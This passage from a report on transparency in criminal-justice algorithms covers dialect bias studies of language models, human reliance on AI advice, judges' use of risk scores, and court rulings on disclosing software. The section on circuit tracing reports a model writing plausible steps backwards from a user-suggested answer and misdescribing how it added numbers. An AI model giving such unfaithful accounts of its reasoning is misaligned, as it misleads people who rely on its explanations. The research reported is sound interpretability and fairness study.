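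All the effects of gender that the models did not mention favoured women, and all those of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Most were between 2 and 6 percentage points, too small to notice in a single case but large enough to affect many people if a bank used the model widely. The applications for loans and university places were synthetic, and the program could test only the facts that another language model had generated. When the researchers planted 40 secret biases in a model, the program found 34 of them.

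A model can mention a fact in its reasoning and still be improperly influenced by it. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of ordinary responses, against 6 percent for GPT-4.1. On loan applications, Grok would note the applicant's background and call it irrelevant. The researchers count this as disclosure, even if the background still affected the decision.

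Some reasons are easier to check because they name something missing, such as a job offer or a home address. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had six small models answer trivia questions by choosing among short profiles, then supplied the fact a model had said was missing and asked again. If a model rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death. As a control, he added an unrelated sentence of similar length instead.

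In one group of three models, when only one of the two sentences changed the choice, the sentence supplying the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the unrelated one. This suggests that the stated reason had some influence on the choice. The result did not hold up statistically with three other models, or when the first three had six options instead of four. In a pilot, about 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing. A prisoner could refute such a reason by pointing to the right page of the file, without knowing anything about the model.

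### Dialect and hypothetical verdicts

A model can also respond to the way a person writes. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared texts in African American English with texts in standard American English. Some of the texts were pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". None of the texts mentioned the writer's race.

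The researchers put each text into a prompt about a hypothetical trial in which that text was the only evidence. They measured the probability the model assigned to each outcome and recorded which outcome had the highest.

| Outcome the model preferred | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

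The results combine several models, the newest of which was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Tests with other dialects and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard English could not fully explain the prejudice.

Asking the models directly about African Americans would have given the opposite impression. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, described African Americans much more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3 did. The average rating of the descriptions rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The average for adjectives associated with the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03.

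The design isolates the effect of dialect, but no real court would convict someone because of a remark about a bad dream, so the design can't show how large the effect would be in a case with witnesses and physical evidence.

Later studies have found the same prejudice in newer models, though they did not repeat the test of verdicts. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, on 35 pairs of short texts. All 19 rated the writers as less hireable when the text was in African American English, and the share of "yes" answers was 31 percentage points lower on average. When only the applicant's name changed, the same models slightly favoured Black applicants, so an auditor who tested only names could conclude that the models had no bias against them. Törnberg reports that models rarely acknowledge such influences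 when asked to justify their ratings.

The prejudice may be worse when a model compares people. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found larger differences when a model rated two equivalent tweets in different dialects together than when it rated them separately. Retraining a model to give both versions the same scores reduced the differences for some traits, but less consistently in side-by-side comparisons. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether the writer of a text was a software engineer or a janitor. It chose janitor for 14 of 15 texts in African American English and 8 of 15 in standard English. The sample is small, and one of the texts labelled standard English contains "ain't".

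In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 recent models play jurors in criminal cases, a setting closer to a courtroom. An emotional plea from the defendant could backfire, as it can with human jurors. Wu varied the defendants' backgrounds and statements but did not test dialect.

Models do not respond to every irrelevant fact. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant influenced the judges but not the model, which followed precedent. A model that ignores sympathy could still be influenced by a defendant's grammar, because sympathy is a familiar distraction that lawyers write about at length, whereas grammar is in the background of everything a defendant says.

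### Tracing the computation inside

These tests all work from outside the model, but researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have tried to read the computation directly. In *Circuit Tracing*, they first train a replacement that imitates parts of the network using *features*, patterns of activity that people can often label, such as one that responds to mentions of Texas. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features are active for a given prompt and how much each contributes to later features and to the output. They can test the graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the graph.

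Researchers have used the method to find a model writing out steps that did not lead to its answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about the research, describes a user suggesting an answer to a hard maths problem. The graph shows the model starting from that answer and working backwards to steps that would lead to it, although the written steps look like an ordinary calculation. In another example, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

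These examples support what researchers inferred from behaviour in the hint tests, but they cover very little of what a model does. Anthropic's researchers write that even on short, simple prompts they capture only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what they see may come from their tools rather than the model. A person needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a parole file can run to thousands of words. Rudin's warning about having two models to check also applies here, because the graph describes the replacement model and may misdescribe the original.

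The first version of the method did not explain the model's attention layers, which move information from one part of the text to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to trace why the model attends to particular parts of the text. Anthropic also released software that lets anyone produce graphs for popular models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). A defence expert could not use this software on a commercial model whose weights the seller keeps secret. Nobody has yet used tracing to explain a real decision about a defendant.

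### Police reports that start as machine drafts

Language models already affect criminal cases through police reports. In 2024, Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, launched Draft One, which transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in missing details, edits the text and signs it. Prosecutors may then rely on the report when deciding on charges, and judges may read it when setting bail.

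Draft One can make mistakes that affect a verdict, even though it does not recommend one, and dialect is a likely source of these mistakes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that they tended to continue African American English in standard English, especially after double negatives such as "ain't nobody". If a witness says "I ain't seen nobody" and the draft says "I saw somebody", the report reverses the testimony. The study did not test Draft One, and the officer might correct the sentence.

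In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that Draft One did not keep the first draft after the officer had copied the text into the department's own system and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said the company designed it this way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

Suppose a report wrongly says a suspect threatened an officer. The recording may show that the statement is false, but without the software's draft, nobody can establish whether the software invented the threat or the officer added it. An officer under cross-examination could blame the software, and a software fault that recurred in hundreds of reports would look like hundreds of separate human mistakes. Publishing the model's weights would not help, because they don't record what the model wrote.

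California passed Senate Bill 524 in October 2025, and since January 2026 it has required police agencies in the state to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official version. Each report must include a notice that AI helped to write it and the name of the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must also record who used the program and which audio or video it worked from.

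A defence lawyer who obtains these records can compare the recording, the draft and the final report to find which stage introduced an error. The comparison requires no explanation from the model and no expertise in neural networks, but someone has to ask for the draft and listen to the recording, which may not happen if the defendant pleads guilty within a few days.

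## Experiments and field studies with the people who decide

Making a model transparent reduces harm only if somebody notices an error and acts on it. To find out whether people do, researchers have given volunteers and clinicians a model's advice and varied how much of the model they could see. Others have studied what judges do with risk scores in real cases.

People can go wrong in two ways. *Overreliance* means following a model's advice when the advice is wrong, but people can also reject advice that is right. For a yes-or-no decision, both mistakes affect the result:

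Share of correct decisions = (share of advice that is right × share of right advice followed) + (share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected)

Suppose 80 percent of the advice is right, and people follow 70 percent of the right advice and reject 50 percent of the wrong advice. They then decide correctly in 66 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5). If a new display leads them to follow all the advice, that figure rises to 80 percent, although they no longer catch any errors. Better average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people have become better at finding mistakes.

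The experiment in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is limited because participants saw only correct advice. Anything that made them agree with it more often would have improved their accuracy.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York City's Upper West Side with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but some participants also saw the model's formula, while for others the model was a black box.

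The two-fact formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This works well for ordinary apartments but badly for one that the researchers invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, as much as it would add for another 700 square feet, which would nearly double the apartment's size.

In the first experiment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who had a black box, even though they could have used the formula to work out that the price was inflated. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made the best estimates, followed by people with a black box and then people with a formula. The second experiment cut all the prices to a tenth, in case New York's prices had confused people, and produced the same pattern.

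Participants who saw the short formula understood it and were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though it was more accurate than they were.

The other two experiments suggest an explanation. When people estimated every price before they saw any model, those with a formula corrected its mistakes about as well as those with a black box. The same happened when a red message warned people that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, but without the message, people with a formula again did worse. The researchers think all the numbers in a formula distract people from the apartment itself. The eight-fact formula, which gave people the most to read, also led to the worst estimates on ordinary apartments.

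These results are a good reason not to assume that showing a busy judge a formula will help. They don't cover typing errors, which make up much of the case for open risk scores, because every participant saw correct facts about the apartments. The participants also weren't experts, and a simple warning removed most of the problem.

The researchers themselves found the flaw by reading the formula. They noticed how much value it assigned to a bathroom and invented apartments to exploit this, which they say would have been harder with a black box. A defence expert or an auditor can study a formula in the same way, with time to think and no decision to make. Publishing a formula could therefore expose an error even if showing it to the judge did not.

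### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For six patients, they saw a model's predictions, which came from a systematically biased version in three cases. About half the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray images.

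Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table shows how it changed with each kind of help.

| Help given | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still did much worse with the biased model than without help. Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could easily have been chance, since the plausible range runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not make up the full loss.

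In the earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, most of the graduate students who had trusted a wolf detector stopped trusting it once they saw that it relied on snow. Those students had studied machine learning and were asked to judge the detector, whereas the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. A highlighted bone on an X-ray may also look less suspicious than a patch of snow, because people expect to see bones on an X-ray.

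Explanations can add little even when a model is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical literature, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw a model's predictions. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5 percent, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

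### Fuller displays and more agreement

More information can also make people agree with a model more often, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 had assessed each price from the photographs, the technical details, and the two combined. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and some people also saw the two separate assessments, written explanations, or both. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined assessment was right 75 percent of the time.

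| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate assessments added | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 67% |

With the fullest display, people agreed with correct advice 77.4 percent of the time, up from 67.8 percent with the barest display, but they rejected wrong advice only 35.4 percent of the time, down from 43.8 percent. They made more correct decisions overall because three-quarters of the advice was correct. If they reacted the same way to a tool that was right only 40 percent of the time about some group, the fullest display would lower their share of correct decisions for that group by about 1 percentage point.

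The fall in rejections is less certain than the rise in agreement. Wrong advice made up only a quarter of the cases, and the differences between the four displays on those cases could be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the groups, showing the separate assessments reduced rejections from 41.9 to 35.8 percent, a barely statistically significant difference. Explanations had no clear effect on rejections.

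The separate assessments changed people's behaviour only when the photographs and the technical details pointed to the same answer. People apparently took this as confirmation, although the researchers had selected the cars so that agreement meant nothing. This reaction was partly reasonable, because agreement between two sources is a good sign with many real systems. But people did not become more careful when the assessments conflicted, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

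These participants would have done better by always following the advice, which was right 75 percent of the time. This is a common result. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. The AI may still have helped them. If a person is right 60 percent of the time alone and 67 percent with a model that is right 75 percent of the time, the person has improved but still does worse than the model. Another meta-analysis they cite found that AI advice improved people's performance and that adding explanations did not improve it further.

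*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Explanations and other interventions helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results are a poor guide to how an experienced judge or probation officer would behave.

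### Making errors cheaper to check

Explanations seem more likely to help when people can check them. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on advice depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether they receive an explanation. For instance, a lawyer can check a stated number of arrests against the file, but can do little to check the bare claim that criminal history raised a score.

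In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an AI system's verdicts. They showed 208 people claims from fact-checking websites, each with a verdict and two source documents that people could open in the same window. The participants had to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the verdict was right or wrong. People who received a written explanation used the documents less often, but turned to them when the explanation seemed weak or flawed.

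Convenience probably matters a great deal. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who received answers with links to sources opened at least one link only 22 to 28 percent of the time. In their own pilot sessions, which had no time limit, people often focused on the documents and ignored the AI. They then limited participants to five minutes per claim and changed the question to draw more attention to the system. Crowded bail courts are more like the timed version, and many hearings allow less than five minutes.

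Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In the apartment experiments, this removed the disadvantage of the clear formula. However, it takes time, and a judge who has already announced a view may be reluctant to change it.

An agency can make it easy to check the entries and arithmetic behind a risk score, but not the forecast itself. Transparency should therefore help people most when an entry is wrong or a rule was misapplied, and least when the score follows correctly from the facts but turns out to be wrong.

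### Race and the use of risk scores

People can also use a score unequally. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 online workers estimate the chance that defendants would be arrested again or miss court if released before trial. Each worker read short profiles of 25 real defendants. Courts had released all of them, so the researchers knew whether each had been arrested again or missed court. Some workers also saw the score from a risk tool that the researchers had built to resemble those used in American courts.

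Seeing the tool's score lowered the workers' false positive rate from 17.7 percent to 14.8 percent. But the tool alone had a rate of 10.1 percent, and most workers who saw its scores still predicted less accurately than it did. The more confident people were in their predictions, the worse they tended to do. Their opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had performed on the defendants they saw.

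The researchers measured the score's influence on the predictions about each defendant:

Influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

Suppose people estimate a defendant's risk at 30 percent without seeing the tool's score, the score is 50 percent, and people who see it estimate 44 percent. The score's influence is (44 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30), or 0.7, which means the estimate moved 70 percent of the way towards the score.

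The score had almost the same influence for Black and white defendants when it was lower than people's unaided estimate. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The effect on the final estimates differed much less. Seeing a higher score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This gap was not quite statistically significant when the researchers compared defendants, but it was when they treated each prediction separately.

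People also went above the tool's score for 30 percent of the Black defendants they assessed and 22 percent of the white defendants. This gap seemed to come mainly from facts such as earlier arrests, which were more common among the Black defendants. The tool's score already included these facts, so people were counting them twice.

In a second experiment, described in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested six arrangements with 1,156 people who assessed defendants and 732 who assessed loan applicants. One arrangement explained the score by naming the factors that had notably raised or lowered it. In another, people gave their own estimate before seeing the score.

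Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the tool's produced the most accurate predictions in both settings. But under every arrangement, including the one with explanations, people failed to adjust their reliance on the tool to its accuracy, and they responded to it in racially biased ways. The experiment did not test a points table that people could recalculate themselves. People can see from a list of factors that earlier arrests mattered, but they can't work out how many points to take off if two of those arrests are wrong.

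Some evidence suggests the same bias in real courts. Green and Chen cite an analysis of Broward County, Florida, where judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants for crossing into a higher risk category. The county uses COMPAS, so the judges could not see how close a defendant had come to the lower category or which entry had put the defendant in the higher one. The analysis does not show whether that information would have changed their decisions.

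### What judges do with a score

Judges often disregard risk scores. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring courts to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. The tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90 percent of defendants. According to Green and Chen, the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then drifted back towards its old level. They cite one analysis that found no effect on racial disparities in Kentucky and, in their later paper, another study that found the disparities grew.

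The best evidence on whether scores improve decisions comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor pretrial tool with public weights. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes the study as the first randomised trial of a risk tool in court. Judges received the assessment in some of the 1,891 cases but not in the others. They chose between release on a signature, a small cash bond and a large cash bond.

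Judges who had the assessment followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time, but they would have reached many of the same decisions without it. Neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate changed significantly, and the result was the same across sex and race.

The trial rules out a large effect but not a modest one. If the cases were split evenly between the groups and about 30 percent of defendants had the outcome, a difference of up to 4 percentage points could arise by chance. The error rates are even less certain, because each is calculated from only some of the defendants.

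The trial's data also suggest that judges had good reason to disagree with the tool. Its recommendations had a higher false positive rate than the decisions of judges working alone, so judges who followed every recommendation would have required cash bonds from more people who did not need them.

#### Good and bad overrides

Whether an override helps depends on why the judge made it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could spare from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often departed from its advice and that its influence weakened over time. A defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with departures towards leniency, while race was associated with departures towards longer sentences for Black defendants.

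Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. They had to assume that people in prison, if released, would have behaved like released people with the same score. This is uncertain because judges may have had good reasons for imprisoning the people they did.

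Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used courts' random assignment of cases to study judges who overrode a pretrial algorithm. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm would have. To learn why, the researchers collected more information from the case reports of 62 judges. The better judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had other aggravating features. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct.

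The better judges therefore seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. To do this, a judge needs to know which facts a score already includes, and an open tool provides that information. But the study did not test whether judges who knew more about the algorithm overrode it more wisely, and 62 judges are too few to establish how good judges differ from bad ones.

In a study of bail decisions, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent. The judges were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. Judges who override a model's forecast because of the seriousness of the current charge could therefore replace a good forecast with a worse one.

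### Why laboratories and courts give different results

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that existing court studies show no sign of overreliance. Participants in Green and Chen's first experiment moved their estimates about 60 percent of the way towards the tool's on average, while judges in Kentucky rejected most of their tool's recommendations for release. Several differences between the laboratory and the courts help explain why the judges followed their tool less.

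Judges have more information than laboratory participants, who usually see the same few facts the model uses and so have little basis for disagreeing with it. A judge also sees the defendant in person and may read police reports and victims' statements. All of this information, whether useful or distracting, gives a judge reasons to depart from the model's score.

Judges also have a different task from Green and Chen's participants, who were paid for accurate predictions. A judge decides what happens to someone, and may impose a prison sentence as punishment even while accepting that the person is unlikely to reoffend. Judges also risk public blame if they release someone who then commits a serious crime, but if they detain someone, nobody can show that the person would have stayed out of trouble. This may be why judges in Kentucky so often rejected advice to release people.

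An online experiment might last 20 minutes, so it can miss habits that form over years, such as a judge coming to ignore a familiar tool. In one older study, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A score can have little direct effect on judges like these, although it might still influence the prosecutor.

Judges can override a tool often without catching its errors. Suppose a tool scores 100 defendants, 20 of them wrongly, and the judge overrides 30 scores. If all 30 were correct, the judge has caught none of the tool's mistakes. Judges who lean towards detention may be especially likely to accept a wrongly high score, because it supports what they already meant to do. Court studies that report only how often judges follow a tool would not show whether judges catch its errors.

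### Comparing open and closed tools in court

The trial of the Public Safety Assessment compared an open score with no score. The studies of Kentucky and Virginia also examined what happened when courts introduced a tool. None of this research measured the effect of secrecy, which would require comparing a score whose workings people can inspect with the same score when its workings are hidden.

A court could make that comparison. In half of its cases, chosen at random, it would give the judge and both lawyers only the score. In the other half, it would also give them the points and the entries behind them. Researchers would then count how many wrong entries the lawyers corrected before the hearing and how many decisions changed as a result. It is important to include the lawyers because they have more reason than the judge to look for mistakes.

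Such a trial would need to be large. If 1 percent of entries were wrong, about 9 percent of nine-factor forms would contain an error. A trial the size of the Public Safety Assessment's would have roughly 160 such forms, or 80 in each group, which is enough to detect a large difference in how often people corrected the errors, but not a small one. The researchers would also have to check every form against the original records to find errors that nobody had noticed.

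## Laws on disclosure and explanation, and how far they are followed

A court that wanted to compare an open risk score with a closed one would first need the closed one's formula. American law seldom gives judges or defendants a right to it, and European law mostly offers people an explanation instead. Disclosure and explanation rules can stop an error from growing only if the information reaches someone who can recognise the error in time to change the decision or repair the tool.

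### Loomis and the written warning

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge did not believe his account of the shooting and also cited his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

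Loomis appealed, arguing that secrecy kept him from checking the accuracy of information used to sentence him, that a score based on a group could not support an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that he could check the answers on his COMPAS report and the public record of his crimes.

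Checking the answers is useful, but it does not reveal how much each one affects the score. Glenn Rodriguez, the New York prisoner, could see the wrong answer on his parole form but could not show the board that it had raised his score.

The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). It also required a written warning in every presentence report with a COMPAS score. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* reports that the warning must mention that the test is proprietary, that it has not been validated in Wisconsin, and that studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as higher risk.

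Requiring judges to give reasons independent of the score could limit the damage from a bad score, but judges can easily meet this requirement. Loomis's judge later said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and nobody can test that claim. The warning is an even weaker safeguard because it gives judges grounds to distrust every score a little, including the correct ones, but no way to find or correct a wrong one.

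Under a 2019 Idaho statute on pretrial risk tools, the public may inspect, audit and test the records that a developer used to build or validate a tool. A party to a criminal case may review all the data and calculations behind the defendant's own score, and the developer cannot use trade secrecy to block the request. A lawyer could use these records to recalculate the score with a mistaken arrest left out. But the statute covers only pretrial tools, so it would not help someone in Rodriguez's position before a parole board.

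### Three rulings on DNA software

American courts have also disagreed about TrueAllele, the commercial program for interpreting DNA mixtures. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeal court refused a request to let independent scientists review the software. Garrett and Rudin quote its reasoning that "it would not be possible to market" the program if people could get it for free.

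New York's highest court reached a similar result in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). The judges acknowledged that the developer had taken part in many of the studies validating TrueAllele, but thought the evidence of its reliability and its acceptance among scientists outweighed this concern. According to Garrett and Rudin, the judges required the defence to show a "particularized" need for the code.

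A New Jersey appeal court ruled for the defence in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors had used TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask that police found after a fatal shooting. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Pickett*, the developer, Cybergenetics, was willing to let an expert inspect the code at a time and place the company chose, while being watched by a company representative and filmed. The expert could not run the code or discuss it with colleagues by email, and would automatically assume all liability for a breach. Pickett's expert testified that these terms would prevent an effective review and that he doubted any expert would accept them. Pickett offered instead to keep the code confidential under a court order, with civil and criminal penalties for any leak.

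Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, argued that access would be unreasonable in any case. The program has about 170,000 lines of code, and he estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish. But an expert seldom has to read a whole program. Someone checking whether it ever discards genetic data can look for the parts that handle missing or weak readings.

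The appeal court held that when prosecutors rely on an expert who used novel software of this kind, the defendant is entitled to the code under an appropriate protective order. Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021), by a Harvard group that had filed a brief in favour of access, notes that the defence expert may examine the code before the hearing on whether the evidence is admissible. If the defence shows at that hearing that the code has a serious fault, the judge can keep the result from the jury.

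New Jersey defendants still have to show a particularized need for source code (Ankney, *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*). If a court requires the defence to name a likely fault before seeing the code, the defence will usually fail, because it needs the code to find the fault. For example, no defendant could have pointed to the undisclosed function in New York City's DNA program before a federal judge opened up its code. The condition is reasonable if the court asks only why the code matters to the case and what the defence's expert would do with it.

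#### Testing a program instead of reading it

Perlin argues that outsiders do not need the code to check a program's accuracy. In Forensic's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, he says that lawyers read code while scientists test it, and compares reading the code to studying a car's blueprints instead of taking a test drive.

Validation studies and code review find different faults. If a bug spoils one result in every 1,000, a validation study of 500 samples would have a 61 percent chance of missing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Someone who reads the right section of code might find the bug in a day and could say which samples trigger it. But reading the code won't reveal how accurate a correctly written program is on a degraded DNA mixture from four people. Measuring that requires tests on mixtures with known contributors.

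Source-code review does not always find serious errors. In a prosecution brief in another murder case, the State of New Jersey disputes a defence expert's claim that such a review had revealed catastrophic errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's rival. The brief accuses the expert of misciting a newspaper article, though prosecutors had an obvious interest in disputing the claim. A review that finds little wrong with a program is also useful, because it gives courts better reason to rely on that program.

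### Trade secrets and gaming

Agencies and companies usually defend secrecy by arguing that rivals could copy an open formula and that the people it scores could learn to cheat it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that courts should not accept either claim without scrutiny. They compare the makers and users of a decision system to an agent hired by the public, who may serve his own interests when he works unobserved. An agency or company can likewise use secrecy to hide bias or careless design as well as to protect an invention.

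Copying is harmful if it discourages companies from developing good tools. But the *Foley* court treated private inspection by a few scientists as giving the program away, when a protective order could have kept the code from competitors. The makers of STRmix have never filed a trade secrets claim, according to Forensic, and have still found plenty of customers. Disclosure could do more harm to a small firm whose formula is its only asset, but even that firm could publish its tool's error rates without helping anyone copy it.

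Cofone and Strandburg define gaming narrowly, as undesirable behaviour that wins someone a good outcome they do not deserve. By this definition, most inputs to a risk score are hard to game. A defendant cannot change his age or his number of earlier arrests by learning how much each affects his score. If he learns that missing a hearing adds two points and therefore attends, his score improves because he has behaved better, which is a benefit of disclosure.

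Interview answers are easier to manipulate, because a defendant who knew the weights could lie about drug use, work or attitudes to crime. An agency could reduce this risk by relying on facts it can verify. Defendants would then also face fewer of the questions about beliefs and friends that Karp found empirically unsound.

The defence is more convincing when people can easily change an input without changing what it is meant to measure. For example, if a bank published the exact payment size that triggers a fraud check, a thief could split one large transfer into several small ones. Cofone and Strandburg argue that even when gaming or copying is a legitimate worry, the owner can usually disclose the training data's characteristics and the main design choices. The bank could describe its data and publish how often it blocks honest customers, while keeping the threshold secret.

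### A federal rule for machine evidence

Pickett's lawyers could question Perlin about TrueAllele because he testified as an expert. A party might instead present a program's output through a technician who ran the program but does not understand how it works. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be reliable, but it does not clearly apply to output presented without an expert. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, proposed Rule 707 to cover such output.

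The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert and exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the draft.

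#### The objections

Some critics thought the rule unnecessary. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). One witness, whose testimony is in a U.S. Courts hearing packet (2026), had searched the case law and found no example of a party offering a generative AI program's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed and said parties were already presenting AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. The witness's search does not refute them, because it covered only generative AI and could not have found evidence that went unchallenged.

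Another critic, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which litigates for free markets, argued that the rule's text would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth answers such concerns by arguing that courts can already admit AI evidence without an expert, so the rule would add a safeguard where none clearly exists. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* similarly supports the rule as a way to stop parties from using software to avoid the scrutiny that a human expert would face.

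#### The revised text

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a stricter version that the committee considered in May 2026. A party offering AI output without an expert at trial would have to show that the output helps the judge or jury, rests on enough data, and comes from reliable methods that were reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the result, although other proof could suffice in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

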